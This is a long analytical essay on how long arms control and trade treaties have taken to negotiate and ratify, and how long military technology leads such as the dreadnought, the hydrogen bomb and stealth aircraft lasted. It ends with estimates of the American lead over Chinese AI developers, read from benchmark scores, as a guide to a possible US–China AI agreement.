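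The faster steps were quick largely because they did not require governments to give up systems, admit inspectors or pass laws, so the arguments that delayed earlier treaties never came up. The convention, which does create legal duties, took more than four times as long as any other step, even though it excludes security and was negotiated without China.

Four or six months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the United States and China could agree to limit AI. They have not begun negotiating such limits, though three years have passed since Biden and Xi first agreed to talk. Johnson's letter to Kosygin led to formal missile talks in slightly less time, and those talks took years to produce SALT I.

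## Why published durations of treaty negotiations differ so much

Historians can correctly put the length of the 1963 test ban negotiations at ten days or almost five years, depending on how they count. Some treaties also took much longer to negotiate than others. Anyone using past treaties to judge how long a settlement on AI might take has to separate these real differences from differences in counting.

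The table lists 19 signed agreements in order of signature, then two sets of talks that ended without a signed agreement. Durations are in completed months and can be off by a month or two where the starting date is vague.

| Agreement | Proposal | Formal talks | Signature | Entry into force | Talks to signature | Signature to force | Proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Jul 1921 | Nov 1921 | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 | 2 | 18 | 25 |
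| London naval treaty | Feb 1927 | Jan 1930 | Apr 1930 | Late 1930 | 3 | About 7 | About 45 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 57 | 2 | 101 |
| Outer Space Treaty | May 1966 | Jun 1966 | Jan 1967 | Oct 1967 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 34 | 20 | 136 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 33 | 35 | 79 |
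| SALT I | Jan 1964 | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 30 | 4 | 104 |
| SALT II | May 1972 | Nov 1972 | Jun 1979 | Never | 78 | – | – |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Nov 1967 | Dec 1973 | Dec 1982 | Nov 1994 | 108 | 143 | 324 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | May 1981 | Jan 1982 | Mar 1985 | Sep 1988 | 38 | 42 | 87 |
| Montreal Protocol | Oct 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 | 15 | 62 |
| INF Treaty | Dec 1979 | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 72 | 5 | 101 |
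| START | May 1982 | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 109 | 40 | 150 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Apr 1984 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 104 | 51 | 344 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | May 1955 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Never | 32 | – | – |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Nov 2006 | Feb 2007 | Dec 2008 | Aug 2010 | 21 | 19 | 44 |
| New START | Apr 2009 | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 10 | 9 | 22 |
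| Arms Trade Treaty | Dec 2006 | Jul 2012 | Jun 2013 | Dec 2014 | 11 | 18 | 96 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | Apr 2022 | Sep 2024 | Not by Sep 2025 | 29 | – | – |
| International control of atomic energy | Dec 1945 | Jun 1946 | None | – | None after 23 | – | – |
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | Sep 1994 | Jan 1995 | None | – | None after 78 | – | – |

The 19 agreements took a median of 32 months and a mean of 41 from first formal talks to signature. The 16 with dates for both proposal and entry into force took a median of about 92 months from one to the other. A writer could therefore use much the same treaties to claim that negotiations typically take under three years or more than seven and a half, depending on the start and end dates chosen.

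### Where the count starts and stops

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a third figure for the partial test ban, six years of bargaining, probably because it includes the disarmament talks of 1957. The range is even wider for the full test ban of 1996, which took 32 months counted from the start of the last set of talks in January 1994, and 454 months counted from the start of the first in October 1958.

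Researchers who compare many agreements have to choose one rule for measuring duration, and their rules differ. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, count from the day governments announce that they will negotiate to the day they announce a deal, which is often weeks or months before signature. Mölders (2016), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, counts until an agreement is in force in every member country. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measures the time from adoption to entry into force for 61 European environmental treaties, which excludes the negotiation itself.

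Subtracting calendar years instead of full dates can add months to a duration. Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, writes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took eight years from adoption to entry into force. The wait was seven years and two months, from December 1997 to February 2005, but subtracting 1997 from 2005 gives eight.

### Which treaties go into the average

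A few very long negotiations can raise the mean much more than the median. The Law of the Sea Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and START each took more than 100 months from the start of talks to signature. Without those three, the mean in the table falls from 41 months to 29, while the median falls only from 32 to about 30.

Published figures for ratification time also depend on how they are calculated. KEI, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, tabulated the time between agreement and entry into force for 21 treaties on other subjects, from outer space to tobacco. The mean is 3.42 years and the median 1.86. Part of the gap between them comes from an error in KEI's table, which dates the 1997 landmine convention's entry into force to 2009 instead of March 1999. Correcting the date lowers the mean by more than six months, to 2.89 years, and the median by less than three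 weeks. KEI's averages also exclude treaties that are not yet in force.

Published durations also depend on which treaties are counted. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight, so the average negotiating time for all 128 would be a poor guide for a treaty that has to send inspectors into data centres. Agreements with independent verification are better comparisons, but they come mostly from one unusual period, the 1990s, when 17 new ones were made. None were made in the 2000s.

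### Talks that failed or are still running

A list of treaties leaves out the negotiations that never produced one, so the average negotiating time calculated from it is too short. In a hypothetical example, six pairs of states begin talks on the same day, and a researcher looks at the results six years later.

| Talks | Result after six years | Months of talks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Treaty | 12 |
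| B | Treaty | 18 |
| C | Treaty | 30 |
| D | Collapsed | 60 |
| E | Still running | 72 |
| F | Still running | 72 |

The three treaties took 20 months on average. All six pairs have talked for an average of 44 months, and that figure will rise as E and F continue. Counting only the completed treaties distorts a forecast even more. Two of the six attempts produced a treaty within two years, a success rate of 33 per cent, but counting only the three completed treaties raises that rate to 67 per cent.

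The average length of world trade talks depends on whether unfinished rounds are counted. Moser and Rose list eight completed rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lasted between 4 and 91 months and averaged 32. The ninth, the Doha round, had run for more than 123 months when they wrote in 2012. Including it at 123 months raises the average to 42, which is still an underestimate because the round was far from finished.

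Failure is also common in smaller trade negotiations. In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) traced every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. She counted talks as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the following 12 months. By that rule, 46 per cent failed, after a total of 1,942 months of talks, or roughly five years per failure. The median time to negotiate a deal was 18 months. Talks often failed when a new leader took office, and talks between Canada and Thailand ended because of a military coup.

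Talks that never begin leave even fewer records. Fearon points out that governments seldom bargain seriously over an agreement they think nobody could enforce, so the record of negotiations over-represents subjects where enforcement looked possible. An American–Chinese treaty limiting AI would not yet appear in any of these data sets, even as a failed negotiation.

### What makes talks longer

Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average. They used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research for studying how long patients survive. The model estimates the hazard, which here means the chance that talks still under way on a given day end in a deal on that day:

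h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀ is the same for all talks, each x is a characteristic such as the number of countries, and each β measures how much that characteristic speeds up or slows down a deal. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of countries is −0.642, so doubling the number multiplies the daily chance of a deal by about 0.64. Talks between countries in different regions had about half the daily chance of a deal that talks within one region had. In a separate version of the model, talks between two parties had 2.8 times the daily chance of talks among three or more.

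These effects are large, since halving the hazard would double the expected length if the hazard stayed constant over time. An American–Chinese negotiation would have only two parties, which would tend to shorten it, but they are from different regions, which would tend to lengthen it. Moser and Rose found no clear sign that countries that already traded heavily with each other finished sooner, though that estimate is very imprecise.

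Mölders found that deeper trade agreements, which reach beyond tariffs into domestic rules, took longer both to negotiate and to ratify. Two-country deals were faster, and less democratic governments were slower. Durations in his sample, which *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) gives as 107 agreements, ranged from just under one year to over ten. Politics outside the talks could stop them, as when China postponed negotiations with Norway after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to Liu Xiaobo. In the 198 trade negotiations that Lechner and Wüthrich studied, democracies were slower when a deal went well beyond what they had previously signed, particularly on services, investment and intellectual property.

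Of the larger studies, only *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) separates security from other subjects. It analysed 168 multilateral agreements, using the kind of data that Gilligan and Simonelli had collected in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* on who made the first proposal and how many states took part. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer and other talks were shorter. Governments may leave it to such organisations to propose the security treaties that no major power is in a hurry to have, so this finding does not show that the United Nations slows down arms control.

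Applying any of these numbers directly to AI would be unwise, because most come from trade talks, where a government that gets a bad deal loses some exports, and several of the samples include only talks that succeeded. The direction of the findings is more useful. Talks take less time when there are fewer parties and the terms are familiar, and the treaties on long-range missiles fit that pattern well.

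### INF, START and New START

American and Soviet negotiators opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, which led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty after 72 months. Their talks on long-range missiles opened in June 1982 and led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) after 109 months. Both figures include a break of more than a year. The Soviet delegates left the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and the two sides did not resume until March 1985. Without the break, the INF talks took about 57 months.

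The INF Treaty was simpler than START because it banned a whole class of missile, so any such missile an inspector found after the deadline for destroying them was a violation. START let each side keep thousands of warheads, so the negotiators had to agree how to count them, how to tell one missile type from another and what inspectors could look at. They could borrow from the INF Treaty, which had already established that Soviet and American inspectors would visit each other's missile sites.

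New START took 10 months. Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced the negotiation in April 2009, formal talks opened in May, and they signed in April 2010. Their negotiators could work from the definitions and notification rules in the old treaty, START, and both governments had inspectors with up to 15 years of experience under it. START's expiry in December 2009 also gave them a natural deadline, although they missed it by four months.

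New START took 10 months to negotiate partly because it built on START, which had taken 109. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much time an inherited text saves, because the later talks also required less of the two sides. Both arsenals had already shrunk a great deal, and relations were much better than in 1982. The United States and China have no earlier AI treaty to revise and no inspectors who know each other's data centres, so START is the closer comparison for a first agreement with real limits.

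### Why a lasting agreement can take longer

Political scientists had mostly argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon agrees that this helps once an agreement exists. But he argues that states first have to choose one agreement out of many, and the longer it will last, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

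In his model each state waits for the other to give in. A simplified version needs only two numbers. Let *s* be how much more a state's preferred deal is worth to it each year than the other side's preferred deal, as a fraction, and let *r* be the rate at which leaders discount future benefits. Waiting a year costs a state a year of the less good deal. Winning brings it the better terms indefinitely, which is worth *s/r* times as much. A state is therefore just willing to wait if the other side gives in at a rate of *r/s* per year. Either side may give in first, so the expected delay is

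*s* / 2*r* years.

In Fearon's example, the preferred deal is 20 per cent better and the discount rate is 10 per cent. He reports an expected delay of one year and a chance of about 63 per cent that agreement comes within the first year. If leaders cared more about the future and discounted it by only 5 per cent, the expected delay would double to two years. This is the slowest outcome that the model allows.

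*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that end dates shorten negotiations. In its random sample of agreements from several fields, those without an end date had taken twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements and those with an end date. Some of the gap may be due to subject matter, since governments may put end dates mostly on less important agreements. An end date can also be a concession to reluctant states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year limit was to Italy and West Germany.

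A state that is ahead has its own reason to wait. Fearon quotes a memorandum of June 1955 in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles wrote that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power, and that "this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon interprets the early arms race as a contest in which the United States expected the Soviet Union to tire first. If the leading state thinks time is on its side and the trailing state expects to catch up, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hold out.

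### Outer space and the seabed

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966 and signed it seven months later, although the treaty has no end date and so, on Fearon's argument, might have taken years. It bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming territory on the Moon. The General Assembly had already endorsed many of its principles in 1963, and no government had to give up an orbiting weapon or a lunar base. In the formula, *s* was therefore close to zero, which gives a short delay at any discount rate.

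Countries had far more to divide in the Law of the Sea Convention. Their negotiators met from December 1973 to December 1982 to settle rules for fishing, shipping, offshore oil and deep-seabed metals in one package, largely by consensus. Developing countries wanted an international authority that would itself mine the seabed, limit production and require companies to share their technology. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

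That argument continued after signature. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. But without the industrial states, the seabed authority would have lacked most of its money and most of the companies able to mine. In July 1994 governments agreed to rewrite the mining terms, dropping the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. The convention entered into force that November, almost 12 years after signature. The states with the technology had won better terms by holding out, but the United States, which got most of the changes it wanted, has still not ratified.

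A published figure of nine years for this treaty leaves out the bargaining over the part that mattered most to the technological leaders.

### After signature

The agreements in the table waited a median of 18 months between signature and entry into force. *Signed but Not Sealed*, an April 2026 study by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues at Uppsala University, tested whether treaty design explains why some signatories never ratify. It used the same database of 128 agreements as Wan and colleagues to calculate each treaty's ratification gap, the share of signatories that had not ratified. The gap was 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty and 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty.

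In the study, the gap between signatures and ratifications had no statistically significant link to the number of verification measures, to procedures for disputes and compliance, or to whether a treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty with inspectors. But the gap reflects which signatories have ratified, not how long they took. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 51 months after it opened for signature, yet its gap is close to zero because Israel is now the only signatory that has not ratified it.

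Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how quickly states joined treaties from 1976 to 2020. They found that states were slower to join treaties with a high degree of legal obligation, although another feature of legal design made them faster. This differs from the previous result but is compatible with it, because a demanding treaty can take longer to gain the same members.

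Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics explains more than treaty design does, and their main example is the United States. They write that its requirement of a two-thirds Senate vote is the highest bar to ratification in any democracy. President Clinton submitted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it two years later by 51 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had never ratified.

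The two-thirds rule does not always cause delay. The Senate approved both the Washington naval treaty and the partial test ban within about seven weeks of signature, and the INF Treaty was in force within six months. The rule mostly adds a risk that a treaty never takes effect, and a president will find that risk hard to judge when talks begin.

Other delays have causes outside the Senate. START took effect 40 months after it was signed because the Soviet Union broke up less than five months after signing it. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet missiles on their territory, and the treaty took effect only after all three had agreed to give them up. In China, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, ratification depends more on strategic calculation and on bargaining between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies.

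Governments can avoid ratification, or limit the wait by applying a treaty provisionally. The Obama administration made the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme a political commitment so that it would not need Senate approval. That also made it easy for the next president to abandon the agreement.

### Deadlines and votes

States had for years discussed cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one government could block a decision. In 2007 a group of states began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process, and set them up to prevent delay. According to Wan and colleagues, states had to accept the goal of the talks before joining, had two years to finish, and could settle disputes by a vote. Campaign groups also took part alongside governments.

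States signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions after 21 months, and Wan and colleagues count 111 states in it. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their current war. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has nevertheless damaged the reputation of states that use these weapons, and they recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons.

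Fearon's argument helps explain the speed. In talks among many states, a state that holds out for better terms risks the others going ahead without it, which gives it a reason to settle. This works only if the others can do without that state. France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain in the 1980s, when the European Community was negotiating its single market.

A vote can also postpone a problem until ratification. India blocked the comprehensive nuclear test ban in Geneva in August 1996, so other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within weeks. But India can still keep the treaty from entering into force, because its ratification is required.

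Deadlines also have a mixed record. Fearon found that the deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves were largely useless for drawing out final offers. In the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. Two rounds later, negotiators let similar deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies.

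Voting would not help the United States and China negotiate a treaty, since neither can outvote the other and neither could usefully go ahead alone. A deadline might help if missing it would hurt both sides. The end of an American lead would act as a deadline only for the United States, and China would have good reason to let it pass.

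## How long military technology leads have lasted

Like treaty durations, the length of a technological lead depends on the start and end points chosen. For six weapons, the table gives the catch-up time, in completed months, from the leader's first working system to the first comparable system of a rival. A ship counts as working when it joins the fleet, a bomb when it explodes, a missile when it flies its full range, and an aircraft when it takes off. For MIRVs, the catch-up time runs from the leader's first flight test to the rival's.

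| Weapon | Leader's first | Rival's first | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 9 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
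| MIRV | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, summer 1973 | About 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, June 1981 | China, January 2011 | 29 years 6 months |

Most of these figures change a good deal if a different rival system counts as the match.

### The dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, had twelve slightly smaller guns but still used piston engines. Germany had no turbine-driven battleship until the *Kaiser* joined the fleet in August 1912. Measuring the British lead to that ship doubles it to 5 years 7 months. German dreadnoughts were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which linked the country's two coasts, until engineers finished widening it in the summer of 1914.

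Britain built more ships in the meantime. When Germany's *Nassau* entered service, the British navy already had four dreadnoughts and three battle cruisers with guns of the same size, so it kept its lead even after Germany had matched the first British dreadnought.

Britain also tried to negotiate during its lead. In 1907, when no other navy had a dreadnought in service, the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, wanted the peace conference at The Hague to discuss limits on arms spending. Germany refused to discuss them.

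### Which Soviet hydrogen bomb counts

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones. In the first American device, Mike, radiation from an atomic bomb compressed a separate store of fusion fuel. This design had no obvious limit on its power. Mike exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but it weighed around 80 tons, so no bomber could carry it.

The Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American Mike test. The device had layers of fusion fuel and uranium around an atomic core, and ordinary explosives squeezed the whole assembly. Its yield was about 400,000 tons of TNT, somewhat less than that of a purely atomic bomb the United States had tested two weeks after Mike. According to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), Hans Bethe's American committee analysed the fallout and concluded that the device was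 not a true hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on the same principle as Mike in November 1955.

The Soviet test of 1955 is the better match for comparing when each country mastered the design. August 1953 is at least as good a date for judging the threat to cities, because the smaller Soviet device tested then could fit in an aircraft. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb light enough for a bomber in March 1954, 20 months before the Soviet test of 1955. But the Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from a plane, and the United States did not do that until May 1956, so the Soviet Union was six months ahead in dropping a hydrogen bomb from a plane.

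Spying helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence atomic secrets that probably saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. Without them, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. Fuchs also knew the American plans for a hydrogen bomb as they stood in 1946, but Bethe wrote that by the end of 1950, calculations had shown every important point of those plans to be wrong.

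The Soviet Union may have learned more from the Mike test than from Fuchs. The test's fallout contained heavy elements that could have formed only in highly compressed fuel, and Bethe called compression the "key to the whole business". He thought the Soviet Union would have needed about three years to study the debris and build a bomb. He could not prove this, and Soviet equipment was probably not good enough for the analysis. There is stronger evidence that Britain learned from debris, because British scientists told Bethe they had got the idea from samples of the 1955 Soviet test's debris that the United States had given them.

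### The proposal to postpone the first test

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Vannevar Bush and the panel's chair, Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. No inspector would have to enter Soviet territory, because each side could detect the other's tests from outside. Bush offered this only as an illustration, but later that month the panel agreed to recommend postponing the Mike hydrogen bomb test, due on 1 November.

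The panel wanted to wait because a successful test would prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push the Soviet Union to work harder on one. The United States and its allies also had more large cities for hydrogen bombs to destroy than the Soviet Union did, and the United States was far enough ahead in atomic bombs to risk waiting. Bush also told Acheson that it was wrong to hold the test days before a presidential election, since the next president would have to deal with the results.

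John Ferguson, an official on the department's policy planning staff, had objected at once that an agreement without inspectors would undercut the US position that disclosure and verification must come first in any disarmament. Paul Nitze, who ran the staff, later gave Acheson the main case against the panel. Nitze expected the Soviet Union to use a ban to catch up and then break it, and he thought being first with the hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into accepting disarmament.

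Others wanted to test first and negotiate afterwards. Murray (1952), one of the atomic energy commissioners, described a successful test in a draft *Memorandum for the National Security Council* as "a unique opportunity" to offer the Soviet Union talks on international control again. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, quickly dismissed the panel's proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. President Truman never saw the proposal. The Mike test went ahead on schedule, three days before the election.

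Bush testified in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of "the only type of agreement that I thought was possible" with the Soviet Union. He was right that the agreement would have been simple. The partial test ban of 1963 took ten days to draft once the negotiators excluded the tests that needed inspectors. Nitze's fear was also reasonable, since the Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing in 1961.

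A ban in 1952 would probably have failed. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, there is no evidence that the Soviet government ever hesitated to build thermonuclear weapons. Its scientists were also less than a year from testing the layered device, which was mostly atomic, so the two governments would have had to decide whether it counted as a "hydrogen bomb". Still, the United States never asked the Soviet government for a ban, though it had little to lose by asking.

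### The missile and the stealth aircraft

The Soviet R-7 missile flew its full range on 21 August 1957, although its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The American Atlas flew its full range 15 months later. The Americans caught up quickly largely because they had been working on Atlas for years before the R-7 flew. They also put their missile into service first, declaring Atlas operational in September 1959, while the Soviet armed forces formally accepted the R-7 in January 1960. The R-7 was slow to fuel and needed an enormous launch pad, so the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. Khrushchev still boasted about Soviet missiles, and the United States responded by building more of its own.

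Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that send very little radar energy back to the receiver. The F-117 first flew in June 1981, but the United States did not admit it existed until November 1988. For those seven years, the United States could not use its lead in open bargaining, because offering to limit the aircraft would have revealed it.

Lockheed's engineers used basic theory that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in 1962. Russia still did not fly a stealth fighter until January 2010, a year before China's J-20, and many Western analysts doubt that the Russian design is very stealthy. Some of the delay must be due to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left the main rival unable to pay for new aircraft through the 1990s.

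A rival can reduce the value of a lead by countering the weapon, even if it never builds one. The United States had a long lead in stealth aircraft, but in 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a missile system that the Soviet Union had designed around 1960.

### Why some weapons are harder to copy

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The organisational change can include new training, new career paths and a willingness to abandon old specialities. On this theory, rich states soon copy an expensive weapon that suits their existing forces, but a weapon that requires a different kind of force spreads slowly even among states that can afford it.

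Aircraft carriers required both money and organizational change. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but only the United States and Japan built carrier fleets that could decide a naval war. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, is cheap, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit the way they worked.

The theory fits the dreadnought fairly well, since Germany had money, shipyards, gun makers and a navy already organised around battleships. The theory is less helpful with stealth, because an air force can fly a stealth fighter without reorganising much, and China had plenty of money by the 2000s.

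Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues instead that copying the leader's research now saves a country that is behind much less time and money than many scholars had assumed. The article accepts that the assumption was roughly true when Germany built its dreadnoughts, but argues that weapons have since become far more complex. Each part has to work with thousands of others, and small faults matter. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They also cite problems with the J-15, an older type of Chinese fighter, as evidence that China was behind in engines as well as in stealth.

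The Gillis told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that industrial espionage has lost much of its value. Blueprints leave out what engineers learn by practice. An essay by the Gillis in War on the Rocks quotes former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

In *Correspondence* (2019), Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the argument in the journal that published it. One weakness is that the comparison of Germany with China does not separate the complexity of the weapons from the countries' starting points. In 1906 Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, whereas China began its work on stealth as a much poorer country with a weak aircraft industry. China's slower progress may reflect where it started as much as the complexity of the aircraft. Jet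 engines are also among the hardest things to copy, so relying on them as an example may overstate how hard it is to copy other weapons.

Events since 2019 have weakened the argument somewhat. China now builds J-20s in large numbers with Chinese engines, and photographs from December 2024 show two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. The Gillis were probably right that copying had become slow, but it still ends a lead eventually.

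Their point about written knowledge applies only partly to AI. A finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored as a computer file, and a thief who copies it can run the model. The skills needed to train the next model or to make advanced chips are much harder to steal.

### Is there a typical lead?

The six leads lasted a median of about three and a half years and a mean of more than seven and a half. The mean is higher mostly because of stealth. Without the stealth lead, it falls to 3 years 3 months.

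| Weapon | Lead under the rule, in months | Different comparison | Lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | 33 | Launch of each ship | 25 |
| Dreadnought | 33 | First German battleship with turbines | 67 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 | Soviet test of August 1953 | 9 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 | First bomb dropped from an aircraft | Soviet Union ahead by 6 |
| Intercontinental missile | 15 | First missile in service | United States ahead by 4 |
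| MIRV | About 60 | First missile in service | About 48 |
| Stealth aircraft | 354 | American F-22 and Chinese J-20, each in service | About 140 |

The median varies less than the individual figures do. It is about three years if we always choose the comparison least favourable to the original leader, and about four and a half years if we always choose the most favourable.

That steadiness is misleading because six cases are very few. If they were a random sample of all military leads, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, and the probability of all six falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. So one could say with about 97 per cent confidence only that the true median lies between the shortest and longest cases, 15 months and 29 years.

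The cases are also not a random sample, because they are famous races between great powers in which the rival eventually produced a match. Omitting leads that nobody has yet closed makes the average too short, just as omitting unfinished talks does for treaties. For example, the American B-2 stealth bomber entered service in 1997, and no other country is known to have an equivalent in service. The sample also omits inventions that several countries reached at almost the same time, and including them would lower the average.

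The range of three to five years therefore describes four of these six leads fairly well but is a poor basis for predicting a seventh. The progress of the rival's programme is a better guide. Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb took four years, almost exactly as long as the American monopoly lasted. Atlas was well advanced when the R-7 flew, so the Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles was short. But the rival usually keeps its progress secret, which is why American officials were so wrong about when the Soviet Union would have the atomic bomb and the MIRV.

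## How far ahead the leading AI developers are

Four of the six weapon leads lasted between about three and five years. Estimates of the American lead over China in AI are measured in months, and in 2026 alone they ranged from a couple of weeks to ten months. Chinese developers released several strong models that year, so part of that range reflects real changes in the lead, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and the method for converting scores into time.

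### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or faults to fix in a program. Developers do not all run the same benchmarks, and the best models soon get nearly everything right on the easier ones. Researchers therefore fit one scale to many benchmarks at once, using a method first developed for exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the version that CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

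p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))),

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way with whole benchmarks.

Once models are scored on one scale, the gap between developers can be measured by comparing release dates. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so American developers passed Kimi's score five months before Kimi came out. Other reasonable ways of measuring the gap give different answers from the same scores.

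| Rule | When American models passed Kimi K2.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First American model with a higher score | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| Smooth progress from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | Late September 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| First American model more than three points better | 5 February 2026 | 2½ months |

The three-point margin is not generous, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

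All three rules measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government that wants to take advantage of its lead needs to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can measure that time until the rival has caught up, so forecasters usually assume it will be about as long as the last catch-up.

### The estimates up to June 2026

Epoch AI calculated its seven-month average by comparing the best Chinese model with past American ones on each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap never fell below four months. The longest gap, 14 months, ran from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat it.

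Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models dates from May 2026. By then Epoch AI had changed its rule, and it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If it had required a strictly higher score, the gap would have been six months. The four-month figure is therefore not good evidence that China had made up three months, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

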